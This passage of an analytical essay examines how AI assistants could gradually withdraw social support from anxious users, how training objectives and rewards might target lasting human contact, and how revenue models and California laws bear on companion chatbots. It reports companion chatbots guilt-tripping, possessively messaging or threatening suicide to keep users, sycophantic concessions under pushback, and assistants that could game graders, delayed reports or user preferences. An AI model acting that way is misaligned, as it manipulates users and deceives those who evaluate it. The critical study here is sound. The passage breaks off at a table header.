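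### Where the rule breaks

The assistant relies entirely on Martin's reports, which may overstate or understate his progress. He might count a nod in the corridor as a conversation because he wants to please the assistant. Or he might stammer through a good chat and report that it didn't count, since socially anxious people tend to underrate how they come across. The assistant could catch some of these mistakes by asking for details. Recording his conversations would catch more, but it would intrude on colleagues who never agreed to it.

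The assistant can also mistake a bad week for failure. Suppose Martin has reached level 1, then catches flu while the woman with the dog is on holiday. If the assistant records three avoided attempts, he returns to level 4 and needs six successful attempts in a row to recover. A third answer, "no opportunity", could leave his level and count unchanged, but it would also give him an excuse, which can be hard to tell from a real obstacle. Helen put off speaking to her colleague on the Monday because he "looked busy", and he may well have been busy.

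The rule also rewards avoidance. If Martin enjoys the role-plays, he can get them back by not talking to anyone. For someone like Hailey, who kept asking ChatGPT whether her messages sounded aggressive, more help after every avoided attempt could lead to more checking. It may be better to respond with an easier task and the same amount of help. The assistant needs to track difficulty anyway, because Martin could reach level 0 by saying good morning eight times without moving further up his exposure ladder.

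He can also ignore the rule. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's restrictions when they had the option. Saha and colleagues warn that abrupt limits on companion chatbots may push young users to other systems. Even if Martin can't switch off the rule, he can open another assistant and ask it for a script. Anyone reading the record would then think he was managing with a check-in, when he was getting as much help as ever.

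To withdraw support as a user improves, the assistant has to remember the user from one session to the next, and memory may make the user more attached to it. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of Replika or Character.AI talked once a week to a plain chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. From the third week, their views of it became much closer to their views of their own companions. No group used a chatbot without memory, so the change could be due to familiarity alone. How participants saw their existing companions also strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot.

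Fading support requires very little memory, though. The assistant could store Martin's level, his count and the conversation he has planned, and delete what he told it about his childhood. That would make it less engaging to talk to, which may be an advantage when the aim is to return him to human contact.

### What happens when AI help stops

Most experiments that remove AI help remove it all at once, so they can't show how well fading (gradual removal) works, but they do show what it has to prevent. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Students who used a version like ordinary ChatGPT had practice grades 48% higher than those of students without AI, and students who used a version with instructions designed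 to protect learning had grades 127% higher.

When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than students who had never had it. The protective version largely avoided this harm, so the design of the help mattered even though the researchers didn't withdraw it gradually. But avoiding harm is a modest result for a version that improved performance in practice by 127%. An assistant that helped Martin rehearse very well might likewise do little for him in the team meeting.

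*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) adds a finding about giving up, which may matter more for Martin. In one experiment, people solved twelve problems with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three and skipped more of them (20% on average). If conversations work the same way, someone who loses his scripts may avoid more conversations than if he had never had scripts. More people seem to have dropped out of the group without AI, which ended with 120 people against 185. If the weakest left, that group's results would be inflated, so the true effect may be smaller.

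Skilled professionals may also get worse at a task after relying on AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several centres. When working without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so AI may not have caused the drop.

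The kind of help seems to matter as well. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi and Zou, 2026) reports two studies of puzzle-like games, with 139 and 111 people. People who asked the AI for solutions did worse later on their own, while those who put their thinking into words did better. People also did better if the AI had explained the current state of the puzzle, and worse if it had told them their next move. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours, and people who are struggling are probably quicker to ask for the answer. Still, the pattern supports taking away Martin's script before taking away the questions that help him think.

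A more encouraging recent experiment found that people kept a habit after the support that taught it was withdrawn. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), some people worked with an AI that also prompted them to think about what they wanted from it. On the next task, without those prompts, they stated their goals more clearly than people who had never been prompted (8.49 against 6.43 on the researchers' scale).

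However, the habit was one of using AI well, and the AI was still available. About 37% of those who had received the prompts just pasted in the wording of the new task, compared with 44% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An assistant could similarly teach Martin to ask it much better questions without making him less dependent on it.

### Whether anyone has shown reliable fading

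No study has yet shown that an AI assistant can reliably reduce its help with social difficulties while its user maintains their progress without that help. The evidence for fading, or gradually withdrawing support, comes from other kinds of learning. The evidence on AI comes mostly from studies that removed it suddenly or adjusted its help within a single task. The Qrobot trial removed the robot all at once, so it can't show whether gradual removal would have worked better.

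Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of children, teenagers and AI and found several designs meant to preserve independence in schoolwork, such as giving hints before answers, leaving parts of a program for the child to write, and withdrawing help once the child showed understanding. None of the studies checked whether students became less reliant on AI over time. For companion chatbots, researchers had proposed natural stopping points and encouragement to reconnect with people, but no one had evaluated these for long enough to find out whether attachment or dependence fell.

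Saha and colleagues searched eight computing conferences and journals for research involving under-18s, so they would have missed a trial with adults or one in a clinical journal. They also found that withholding answers isn't enough by itself. In one study, step-by-step help with writing increased reliance among weaker students, who had trouble getting through all the feedback in time.

Developers of educational tools are fairly open about the difficulty of withdrawing support. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace training system that restricts what learners can request once they begin an independent project. Its developers call this a response to scaffolding theory, "not a validated adaptive fading algorithm", and the system does not estimate learners' competence. Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, argue that it is hard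 to judge when and how to fade an AI's help because that help continually adapts to the learner. They want systems that can distinguish finishing a task from lasting mastery. In Martin's case, a system would need to distinguish one good Thursday from a change in how he deals with colleagues.

### Who decides when help ends

Some young adults say they would like an AI assistant to withdraw its support. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 Americans aged 20 to 25 with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression to design AI support for difficult emotional situations. One wanted help that would gradually decrease until "you take the training wheels off". Another thought an AI should stop responding when a user kept asking the same question. Most preferred a gradual withdrawal.

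These answers are weaker evidence of demand than they look. The scenario about learning to handle emotions described the support as "intended to help you need it less over time", so participants were partly agreeing with the wording they were given. They were also imagining a future assistant, and it's easier to approve of losing help in principle than just before a difficult conversation.

The two suggestions also conflict. If Martin asks for the third time how to start a conversation, he may need more help, or he may want reassurance, which another answer won't give him. Martin is more likely than the assistant to know which, though he may not want to admit it.

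The best argument for letting users set the pace is that they know their own circumstances. Martin knows that he had flu and that the office was half empty. He can also weigh things that no rule includes, such as how much he enjoys the role-plays. A developer who takes seriously OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants should not have the assistant reduce his help without telling him.

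Letting users decide when to reduce support may work best for the people who need it least. In Wan and Hwang's interviews, the people who cut down their AI use on their own were mainly those who thought it had helped them. Hailey had come to distrust her own judgement, so if an assistant had asked whether she was ready to send an email unchecked, she would probably have said no, perhaps for years.

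Letting the system decide when to reduce support could overcome that hesitation, but it may misjudge Martin because it has only his chats to go on. If it helps for too long, he becomes more dependent. If it stops too soon, he may give up on his colleagues, or lose support just as his depression returns. Help in a crisis should always remain available, whatever his level.

A reasonable compromise is for Martin to agree to a rule while he is calm, see his current level at all times, and have the assistant propose each change. He could refuse a change, and the assistant could ask why. If he demanded a full script at level 2, it could ask him to write his own first line and then help with the rest, much as Hou and colleagues' tutor asks for a decision before revealing one. He would still get what he asked for, slightly more slowly. This assumes the assistant proposes less help at the right time,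 which developers would have to reward in training.

Asking Martin to predict how he would manage alone might also help him decide whether to accept less help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people practised fractions, some with an AI, then predicted how many of six test problems they would solve without it, and then took the test. Martin could make a similar prediction before an unaided conversation. If he expected to freeze and didn't, that would be a better reason to accept less help than an assistant's assurance that he was ready.

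### Needs that last

Some help should not be withdrawn. *LearnAdapt Praxis* draws on the learning scientist Roy Pea's distinction between scaffolding, which the learner outgrows, and resources that people go on using to do something well. Glasses are a lasting resource, so an optician hasn't failed if a patient still wears them after ten years.

An assistant can also be a lasting resource. An autistic user may always want help reading the tone of messages, and the Elon respondent isolated by poor health may want conversation for as long as the illness lasts. Gradually withdrawing that help would make their lives harder without teaching them anything. It makes more sense to do so for tasks the user wants to do alone and could plausibly learn through practice.

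The same person can need some support to continue and other support to be withdrawn. Suppose a dyslexic manager has an assistant check every email she sends. Taking away the spelling check would only give her more misspelled emails. But if she has also started asking whether each email sounds angry, which she used to be able to tell, the assistant could let her judge the tone herself and keep correcting her spelling.

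## What a model would have to be trained to pursue

An assistant is unlikely to offer Martin less help as he improves unless its training rewards doing so. The usual reward, a score for each reply, could easily discourage it. As in Helen's case, a rater who sees only the text may score a reply that keeps Martin talking higher than one that says "Let's leave it there tonight."

More careful raters would face the same difficulty. Ending the conversation suited Martin, who had a plan, but it would be the wrong reply to someone who had just been bereaved. The same script can help him in his first week and hold him back in his tenth. Fading happens over months of conversations, so raters can't detect it by scoring a single reply.

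### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Ratings may even favour the wrong replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

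When conversations concerned users' actions, Claude most often supplied a complete script. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Users sent the messages with little or no change and came back for the next one. In another group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately, with some writing, "It wasn't me." All these users were in touch with other people, so a developer who only counted messages to friends and partners would have recorded a success.

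Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent words that weren't their own, partly because expressions of regret counted as signs. But people who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated their conversations above average. Asking for ratings later therefore helps only if users can recognise what went wrong.

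These figures suggest that a developer can't rely on such ratings to discourage this behaviour, but they don't show that users like the harmful part. A thumbs up applies to the whole conversation, which may have been useful in other ways, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who press the button are also unusual.

A reward model trained on more careful comparisons did not discourage disempowering replies either. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering replies among those selected hardly changed as the batches grew, whereas it would have fallen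 if the reward model had penalised them. The model that labelled the replies was sometimes inconsistent, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may be even smaller than the one they measured.

Anthropic's study of personal guidance shows how users can draw agreement out of an assistant by pushing back. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, Claude agreed excessively in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Suppose Helen tells the assistant that it doesn't know what her colleague is like, and it concedes that he sounds manipulative. She will probably rate that reply higher than the more cautious one before it. Anthropic warns that endorsing a one-sided account can create or deepen a rift, which would also affect the colleague, but he doesn't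 rate the reply.

### An objective that looks beyond the conversation

If the aim is more human contact that lasts without the assistant, the training objective has to mention it. One candidate is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(\pi) - Y(\pi_0)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving: what the assistant would reply to any message at any point. Two versions of a model are two policies. $Y(\pi)$ is how a user fares after having an assistant that follows $\pi$, on an outcome that the user endorsed before starting. Martin might choose hours a week spent with people, and someone else might choose ringing their brother every Sunday. The measurement comes after the help has stopped, so conversations that Martin can manage only with a script don't count. (Someone like the dyslexic manager would keep the spelling check and lose only the help she wanted to outgrow.)

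The reference policy $\pi_0$ can be an ordinary assistant or no assistant at all, and $Y(\pi_0)$ is how the same user would have fared under it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over users and chance events such as flu. $J(\pi)$ is therefore the average improvement the assistant causes.

Suppose Martin goes from spending four hours a week with people to seven while using the assistant. A friendly newcomer also joined his team during that period, and he would have reached six hours without the assistant. The assistant therefore added one hour, although a before-and-after comparison would show an increase of three. Nobody can observe Martin both with and without the assistant over the same period, but developers can estimate the average difference by giving different assistants to randomly chosen groups.

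If every policy is tried on the same kind of users, subtracting $Y(\pi_0)$ takes the same amount off every score, so it doesn't change which policy comes first. But without the subtraction, we couldn't tell whether users of even the best assistant would have been better off without it. Subtracting $Y(\pi_0)$ also prevents an assistant from scoring well just because its users were already sociable. An assistant sold mainly to sociable students would have a high $Y$, but its $J$ would be zero if they would have been just as sociable without it.

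Whether a policy seems to help can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose an ordinary assistant reduces the time its users spend with other people by 30 minutes a week, and a retrained one reduces it by 12. Users of the retrained assistant spend 18 more minutes a week with others than they would with the ordinary one, but 12 fewer than they would with no assistant. This is a realistic worry if Zhao and colleagues are right that people see more of each other when they give up AI. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor could report steady progress even though every version left users with less company than they would have had with no assistant.

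### Three invented assistants

The figures below are made up. They describe three assistants offered to similar people, who all said at the start that they wanted more time with others.

| Assistant | Average rating (out of 5) | Still using it after 90 days | Change in weekly hours with people, compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm companion | 4.6 | 80% | −0.5 |
| Coach | 4.2 | 45% | +1.5 |
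| Brusque redirector | 3.1 | 15% | 0 |

The warm companion listens, agrees and is always available. The coach rehearses a conversation with the user, suggests a person and a time, and offers less help as the user manages more on their own. The brusque redirector tells every user to talk to a friend and ends the chat.

A developer who judged by ratings or retention would choose the warm companion. One who thought that less use was always better would choose the brusque redirector, whose users mostly left without benefiting. The coach ranks first only under $J$. Retention alone can't show that the coach did more than the redirector for the people who left, because users stop logging in both when they find friends and when they lose patience.

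A company could make the same choice and still use ratings. Suppose it scores each assistant by adding its rating to $w$ times the change in hours of human contact. The companion scores $4.6 - 0.5w$ and the coach $4.2 + 1.5w$, so the coach scores higher when $w$ is above 0.2. On these numbers, the company has to measure human contact but needs to give it only a small weight.

The training objective must also measure human contact for everyone who started using the assistant, including those who stopped. Suppose the 15% who kept using it each gained two hours of contact, and the other 85% each lost about 20 minutes because being turned away discouraged them. The overall change would be roughly zero, but a survey sent only to current users would show a gain of two hours.

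An average can also hide serious harm. The coach would still score +1.5 if nine users in ten gained 2.5 hours and the tenth lost 7.5, perhaps because the coach had encouraged a confrontation that ended a close friendship. Developers would need a separate limit on how many users end up worse off, and by how much.

### Written rules and model graders

The easiest way to train towards such an objective is to guess which behaviour would achieve it, write a description of that behaviour, and have a model grade replies against the description. Anthropic already does this to reduce excessive agreement in relationship advice. The method requires rules, invented conversations and a capable grader, but developers don't have to wait to see what happens to users.

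OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's written rules and its commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That phrase leaves much to the judgement of whoever decides which time is beneficial. OpenAI also acknowledges that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. A grader reading the same conversation would know little more about that situation.

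Graders also tend to reward what is easy to see. If a rule tells the assistant to encourage human contact and the grader scores each reply separately, the assistant can gain points by nagging the user about friends in every reply, even when the user wants a soup recipe. Sharma and colleagues found a small example in their own grader, which sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained against that grader could learn to add the phrase while still making the user's decisions. Scoring whole conversations and penalising repeated suggestions would help with nagging, but the rules would still be a guess about what brings people together.

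Training may also fail to carry over from invented conversations to real ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An assistant trained on examples in which users write "I'm lonely" might suggest calling a friend when it sees those words, but fail to suggest it when a user asks about the same email for the third night in a row.

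However, some evidence suggests that training can carry over beyond the cases it covers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The improvements from the best methods carried over to a held-out benchmark, multi-turn audits and larger models. Anthropic's training on relationship advice coincided with less sycophancy in other areas as well. A May 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that later training generalises better if a model first learns to understand the document that sets out its intended behaviour.

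The ten failures in the work by Chen and colleagues had public benchmarks, so the agents could see at once whether a fix had worked. No comparable benchmark exists for whether an assistant leaves its users with more company, because that result doesn't appear in the text of a conversation. A developer could train away nagging and flattery fairly reliably and still not know whether a user eats lunch with anyone.

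### Asking users weeks later

A more direct method is to ask users what happened. Anthropic proposes follow-up interviews with people who received guidance from Claude, since transcripts don't show what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also call for training that accounts for long-term outcomes. Martin could state his goal in January and report his hours with other people in April. Training could then reward the assistant's behaviour that came before a good report.

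This needs users who agree to be followed for three months and a record that links their conversations. By April, Martin may have exchanged a thousand messages with the assistant, and a developer can't tell from a single number which of them helped. The number is also noisy. If changes in weekly hours vary between people with a standard deviation of six hours, a developer would need about 250 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the coach's gain of 1.5 hours. Training a reward model usually takes thousands of comparisons, and each of these would take three months.

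Using delayed reports to choose between finished models is more realistic. A developer could train three candidates with different written rules, give each to a randomly chosen group of willing users, and release the one that got the best reports. The developer would then be using the reports to correct the guesses in the rules a few times a year.

If the reports become a reward, the assistant can raise them without improving anyone's life. It might tell Martin in March that he has been spending much more time with people lately, so that he remembers the month more favorably. It might be so encouraging that he is reluctant to give a bad report. Users who have given up on the product may not answer, so the assistant could be rewarded for driving away people who are doing badly. Somebody other than the assistant should therefore ask the questions, the assistant shouldn't see the answers, and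 people who left should get the same questions as people who stayed. Even then, a person can sincerely report an improvement that the assistant has talked them into believing.

### Predicting the outcome from early signs

To avoid waiting three months for each result, developers could follow one group of users for that long, fit a model that predicts the outcome from signs in the first week, and then reward the assistant based on the predicted outcome. These signs might include the user naming a particular person, agreeing on a time, or reporting a first attempt.

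A sign that predicts well can still be a poor thing to reward. Suppose users who make a plan in the first week go on to gain two hours, while those who don't gain none. If an assistant persuades more users to make a plan, raising the share from 30% to 90%, the predicted gain is 1.2 hours per user. But people who plan unprompted may already be less afraid. If the plan itself causes only half an hour of the two-hour difference, the real gain is 0.3 hours. The prediction gets worse as training continues, because the assistant finds more ways to get users to make plans they don't carry out.

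Rewarding attempts at contact could do more harm. It would reward the assistant for pushing Martin to invite colleagues for drinks before he is ready, or for urging a user to ring a mother she has good reasons to avoid. Developers could exclude contact the user didn't want, but they would have to ask the user, and the assistant could influence that answer too. They would also need to collect new three-month outcomes after each round of training to check that the signs still predicted them.

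The length of time a reward covers also matters. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that recommends content. If the system counts only the next click, it will always choose clickbait. If it counts clicks over a longer period, it can detect that clickbait makes users lose trust and click less. By the same reasoning, a reward that covers three months might reveal a drawback of the warm companion that a rating given the same night would miss.

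But Carroll and colleagues also show why rewarding a system over a longer period isn't always safer. Some kinds of influence take many conversations, and a system rewarded only for a single evening has no incentive to attempt them. A system rewarded over three months can weaken a user's interest in other people early on and collect the reward for the rest of the period.

### Simulated hindsight

Another way to avoid the wait is to simulate the outcome. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advises a simulated customer, who decides whether to buy something. A second model then simulates what happens next, for instance that the new television lacks the resolution the customer wanted. A language model acting as the customer judges the advice only after this simulation.

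The order matters because a customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation hasn't used the television yet. The rating reflects their expectations, which the chatbot has just shaped. The chatbot can therefore get a better rating by being useful or by being overoptimistic. The simulated outcome comes from a model that has no access to the sales conversation, so raising the customer's hopes no longer improves the rating.

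Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given with simulated hindsight, then tested them with 200 people in an invented online shop. The first column below shows people's satisfaction before they learned whether the product met their requirements, and the second shows their satisfaction afterwards. Regret is how often buyers wanted to return the product.

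| Training | Rating before (out of 5) | Rating after (out of 5) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Before people learned the facts, they could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options did. Some of this honesty carried over to other tasks. On tests for made-up information, the hindsight model averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before any of this training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

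This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can change what a model learns, but weaker evidence that the method would work for Martin. In the shop, a hidden table listed every product's features, which was enough to determine whether the purchase was a mistake. A simulator for Martin would have to predict whether he goes into the kitchen, how the woman with the dog responds, and what he makes of it a month later. Liang and colleagues say that longer, more complicated chains of events will need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

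They also argue that the simulator's mistakes do less damage than a customer's mistaken expectations, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's mistakes by what it tells the customer. That protects against flattery, but not against a simulator that is consistently wrong in one direction. If the simulated colleagues are always pleased to be asked for a drink, training will reward the assistant for encouraging Martin to ask everybody, including people who would rather be left alone. Developers could find such errors only by comparing the simulated months with what happened to real users. Simulated hindsight therefore still depends on some delayed reports, though it may need far fewer of them.

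### Rewarding what a person is able to do

All these methods assume a goal such as hours spent with people. Developers could instead reward an assistant for increasing what its user is able to do, and let the user decide whether to do it. Sharma and colleagues recommend including empowerment as a signal in reward models, though they don't propose a formula for it.

In a simple version, a person who can reliably bring about $n$ different results has a score of $\log_2 n$. At first, Martin can only bring himself to eat lunch in his car, so $n = 1$ and his score is 0. If he could also eat alone in the canteen, with one colleague or with a group, $n$ would be 4 and his score would be 2. The score wouldn't drop if he still sometimes chose the car. This measure suits adults who prefer an AI's company, because the assistant has no reason to argue with their choice as long as they could choose otherwise.

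However, the formula doesn't account for how much each option matters. Being able to sit alone at any of four tables also scores 2. The formula could even give an assistant a reason to discourage commitments, since a weekly dinner with a friend rules out other uses of the evening. Somebody would have to decide which abilities matter, which brings back much of the judgement the formula was supposed to avoid.

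Ability is also hard to measure. An assistant can easily inflate a user's confidence, so developers would need to test what people can do without the assistant by asking them to attempt something they had agreed to try. Not every lost ability matters. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost any power over their life. Losing the ability to write to a friend without help, as Hailey feared she had, is more serious because people express what they care about through such messages.

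Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, an empowered person may still be alone. Someone who values deep friendship and keeps investing in it counts as empowered even if distance or other people's priorities prevent it. This definition is sensible for judging whether an assistant respects its user, but it would be a poor measure of whether the user has any company.

### When the assistant changes what the user wants

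A deeper problem with every objective that depends on what users want is that the assistant can change what they want. Suppose Martin says in January that he wants to eat lunch with his colleagues. After three months with the warm companion, he says he has realised that he prefers his evenings with the assistant and doesn't mind eating lunch in the car. If developers go by what he says in April, they will count the companion as a success.

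Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical framework for this problem. The usual framework for training an AI system has one fixed reward function. In theirs, the reward function depends on the person's current state of mind, $\theta$, which the system's actions can change. The person can therefore judge the same action good in one state of mind and bad in another.

In their example, a system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would initially rate the first conspiracy video at −100, but once it has changed his mind, he would rate each further one at +100. The total is 0 after two videos and +100 after three, which is better than leaving him alone. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead, even though he would have objected at the start.

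They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count and find fault with all of them. Applied to Martin, five of these look as follows:

| Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Martin's at each moment | The assistant gains by making him easier to please |
| Martin's at the end | The assistant can use any means to win him over by then |
| Martin's at the start | He can't change his mind, even for good reasons |
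| Martin's as it would have developed without the assistant | He gets no credit for growing in ways he wouldn't have managed alone |
| Every version of Martin must prefer the assistant to none | The only acceptable assistant may be one that does nothing |

Because $J$ requires an outcome that the user endorsed beforehand, it relies on Martin's initial judgement. This protects him from the warm companion, but it could also tie him to a mistake. He might discover in March that he dislikes lunch in a noisy canteen and loves singing in a choir. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who most wants to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An assistant that held him to that ambition would serve him badly. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that encourages a user's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorses them and it was trained on his preferences.

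Developers can't simply forbid the assistant to influence users' preferences, either. If Martin comes to enjoy conversations he used to dread, his preferences have changed, as intended. Carroll and colleagues count a change as influence if it differs from what would have happened without the system. $J$ makes the same comparison with $\pi_0$ for outcomes, and developers could make it for preferences by asking randomly chosen groups, at the start and after three months, whom they would rather turn to with a problem. The trial that Shi and colleagues analysed made a similar comparison between people assigned different topics to discuss with ChatGPT.

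Such a difference shows that the assistant changed people, but not whether they are worse off. The design could let users revise their goals at agreed times, ideally after a week or two without the assistant and with someone other than the assistant asking. If Martin still wants his evenings alone after two weeks without the companion, that answer deserves more weight than one he typed to it at midnight. The companion may still have influenced his answer, since after three months of its easy company he may have fewer invitations from other people to compare it with.

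## Commercial incentives and legal duties

In the invented comparison of three assistants, the warm companion kept far more of its users than the coach did. A company that could build either would choose which one to sell based partly on how its customers pay.

### How each kind of revenue responds

Suppose Martin sends an assistant 600 messages in a bad month and 100 in a month when he mostly manages alone. Each reply costs the company one cent. The company could charge him $20 a month, earn two cents per message from advertisers, or charge him five cents per message. With these made-up prices, its monthly profit would be:

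| Source of revenue | 600 messages | 100 messages | Martin leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $14 | $19 | $0 |
| Advertising | $6 | $1 | $0 |
| Charge per message | $24 | $4 | $0 |

If a company earns money from advertising or charges per message, it loses a little whenever a user talks to a colleague instead of the assistant. If it charges a subscription, it earns more when the user keeps subscribing but uses the assistant less, as a gym does with members who stay at home.

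But people eventually cancel subscriptions they no longer need. If Martin improves over six months and averages 350 messages a month, the company makes $99 from his subscription. If he stays at 600 messages a month for two years, it makes $336. Dating apps have a similar problem, since two people who meet on one and settle down both stop paying.

A subscription can also make it harder to leave a companion chatbot. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about these chatbots that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. They argue that subscriptions, memory limits and changes of model can turn emotional attachment into economic dependence. Someone who has spent a year telling a chatbot about their life may keep paying to avoid losing that history.

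### When success could pay

An insurer or employer could pay the company for each user who reaches an agreed goal and maintains it after the help ends. In Martin's case, any payment above $237 would make the six-month course more profitable than two years of subscription.

The payer may want something different from Martin. An insurer might accept a lower score on an anxiety questionnaire as success, and he could lower his score by avoiding meetings. An employer would probably care more about meetings than about lunch, and might find out that he has an anxiety disorder. The company would also have a reason to enrol people who were going to improve anyway, unless the payer compared them with similar people who didn't have the assistant.

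Referral fees would give an AI company a financial reason to direct users to other people, for instance by paying it when a user joins a class or starts seeing a therapist. But the company would earn no fee when a user calls her sister, so it would gain more by suggesting a therapist even when that call would be enough.

A company with a general-purpose assistant can more easily profit from returning users to human contact, because users like Helen still need the assistant for other tasks, such as spreadsheets. Personal messages are such a small share of ChatGPT's total that losing all of them would barely affect revenue. A company might still value those messages if confiding in an assistant makes users less likely to switch to a rival. And if Zhao and colleagues are right that ordinary use of AI for work displaces human contact, the company has no financial reason to reduce this effect.

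### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some products already discourage users from leaving. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) cites earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues in which companion chatbots acted disappointed when users left. For their own study, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were about 18 to 25. Most of them also shared parts of their chats.

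When one woman told her Replika companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people, it replied that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." A test that checked only for encouragement to see other people might give that reply full marks. Another woman was visiting her boyfriend when her Character.AI companion sent notifications to her phone, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" When a third woman tried to end a relationship with a character that had become possessive, the character threatened suicide.

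Some of this behaviour brought in money. One participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and after she used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, she had to pay for more.

Six of the 16 participants had used general-purpose assistants rather than companion apps. One of them told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it replied by wondering whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. An assistant meant to provide temporary support should encourage that outcome.

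Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users from leaving. Their interviews show what some chatbots did, but not why. For example, another user had created the character who threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book. A model playing a jealous lover may also produce jealous lines that no one at the company asked for. The sample was small and included people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so it can't show how common such replies are. Whatever the cause, a company that earns money when users stay has little reason to look for the problem.

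### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's commitment not to optimise for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" addresses this incentive directly. The commitment is hard to verify because, as OpenAI explains, some of its public commitments concern its intentions in training and go beyond directly measurable behaviour.

Outsiders can check how a model replies. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible, and anyone can say goodbye to a chatbot and see how it responds. They can also see what the service costs and how many steps it takes to cancel. But they can't see what the company rewarded in training, or whether managers rejected a version because people spent less time with it.

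The Model Spec also covers only the model, but users use a whole product, including features such as memory. Even if the model ends a conversation gracefully, the app could still send Martin a notification ten minutes later.

Regulators can sometimes force changes that outsiders can only ask for. Chen and Hiniker describe how the dating company Match Group used messages like "someone likes you" to get people to subscribe. A permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission now restricts deceptive advertising by the company and requires it to make cancellation simpler. But that case concerned deception, and an AI companion can be hard to leave without deceiving anyone.

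### California's two laws

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, SB 243, in October 2025. Its final text (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance.

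ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably fit this definition, since people don't use them only for work. But an analysis prepared for the California Legislature contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, so a company could argue that lawmakers meant to cover only companion products.

Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It uses the same definition and is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. According to his family's Senate testimony, ChatGPT had claimed to know him more deeply than his own brother did. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. The final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The two laws compare as follows:

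| | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | July 2027 for the main duties |
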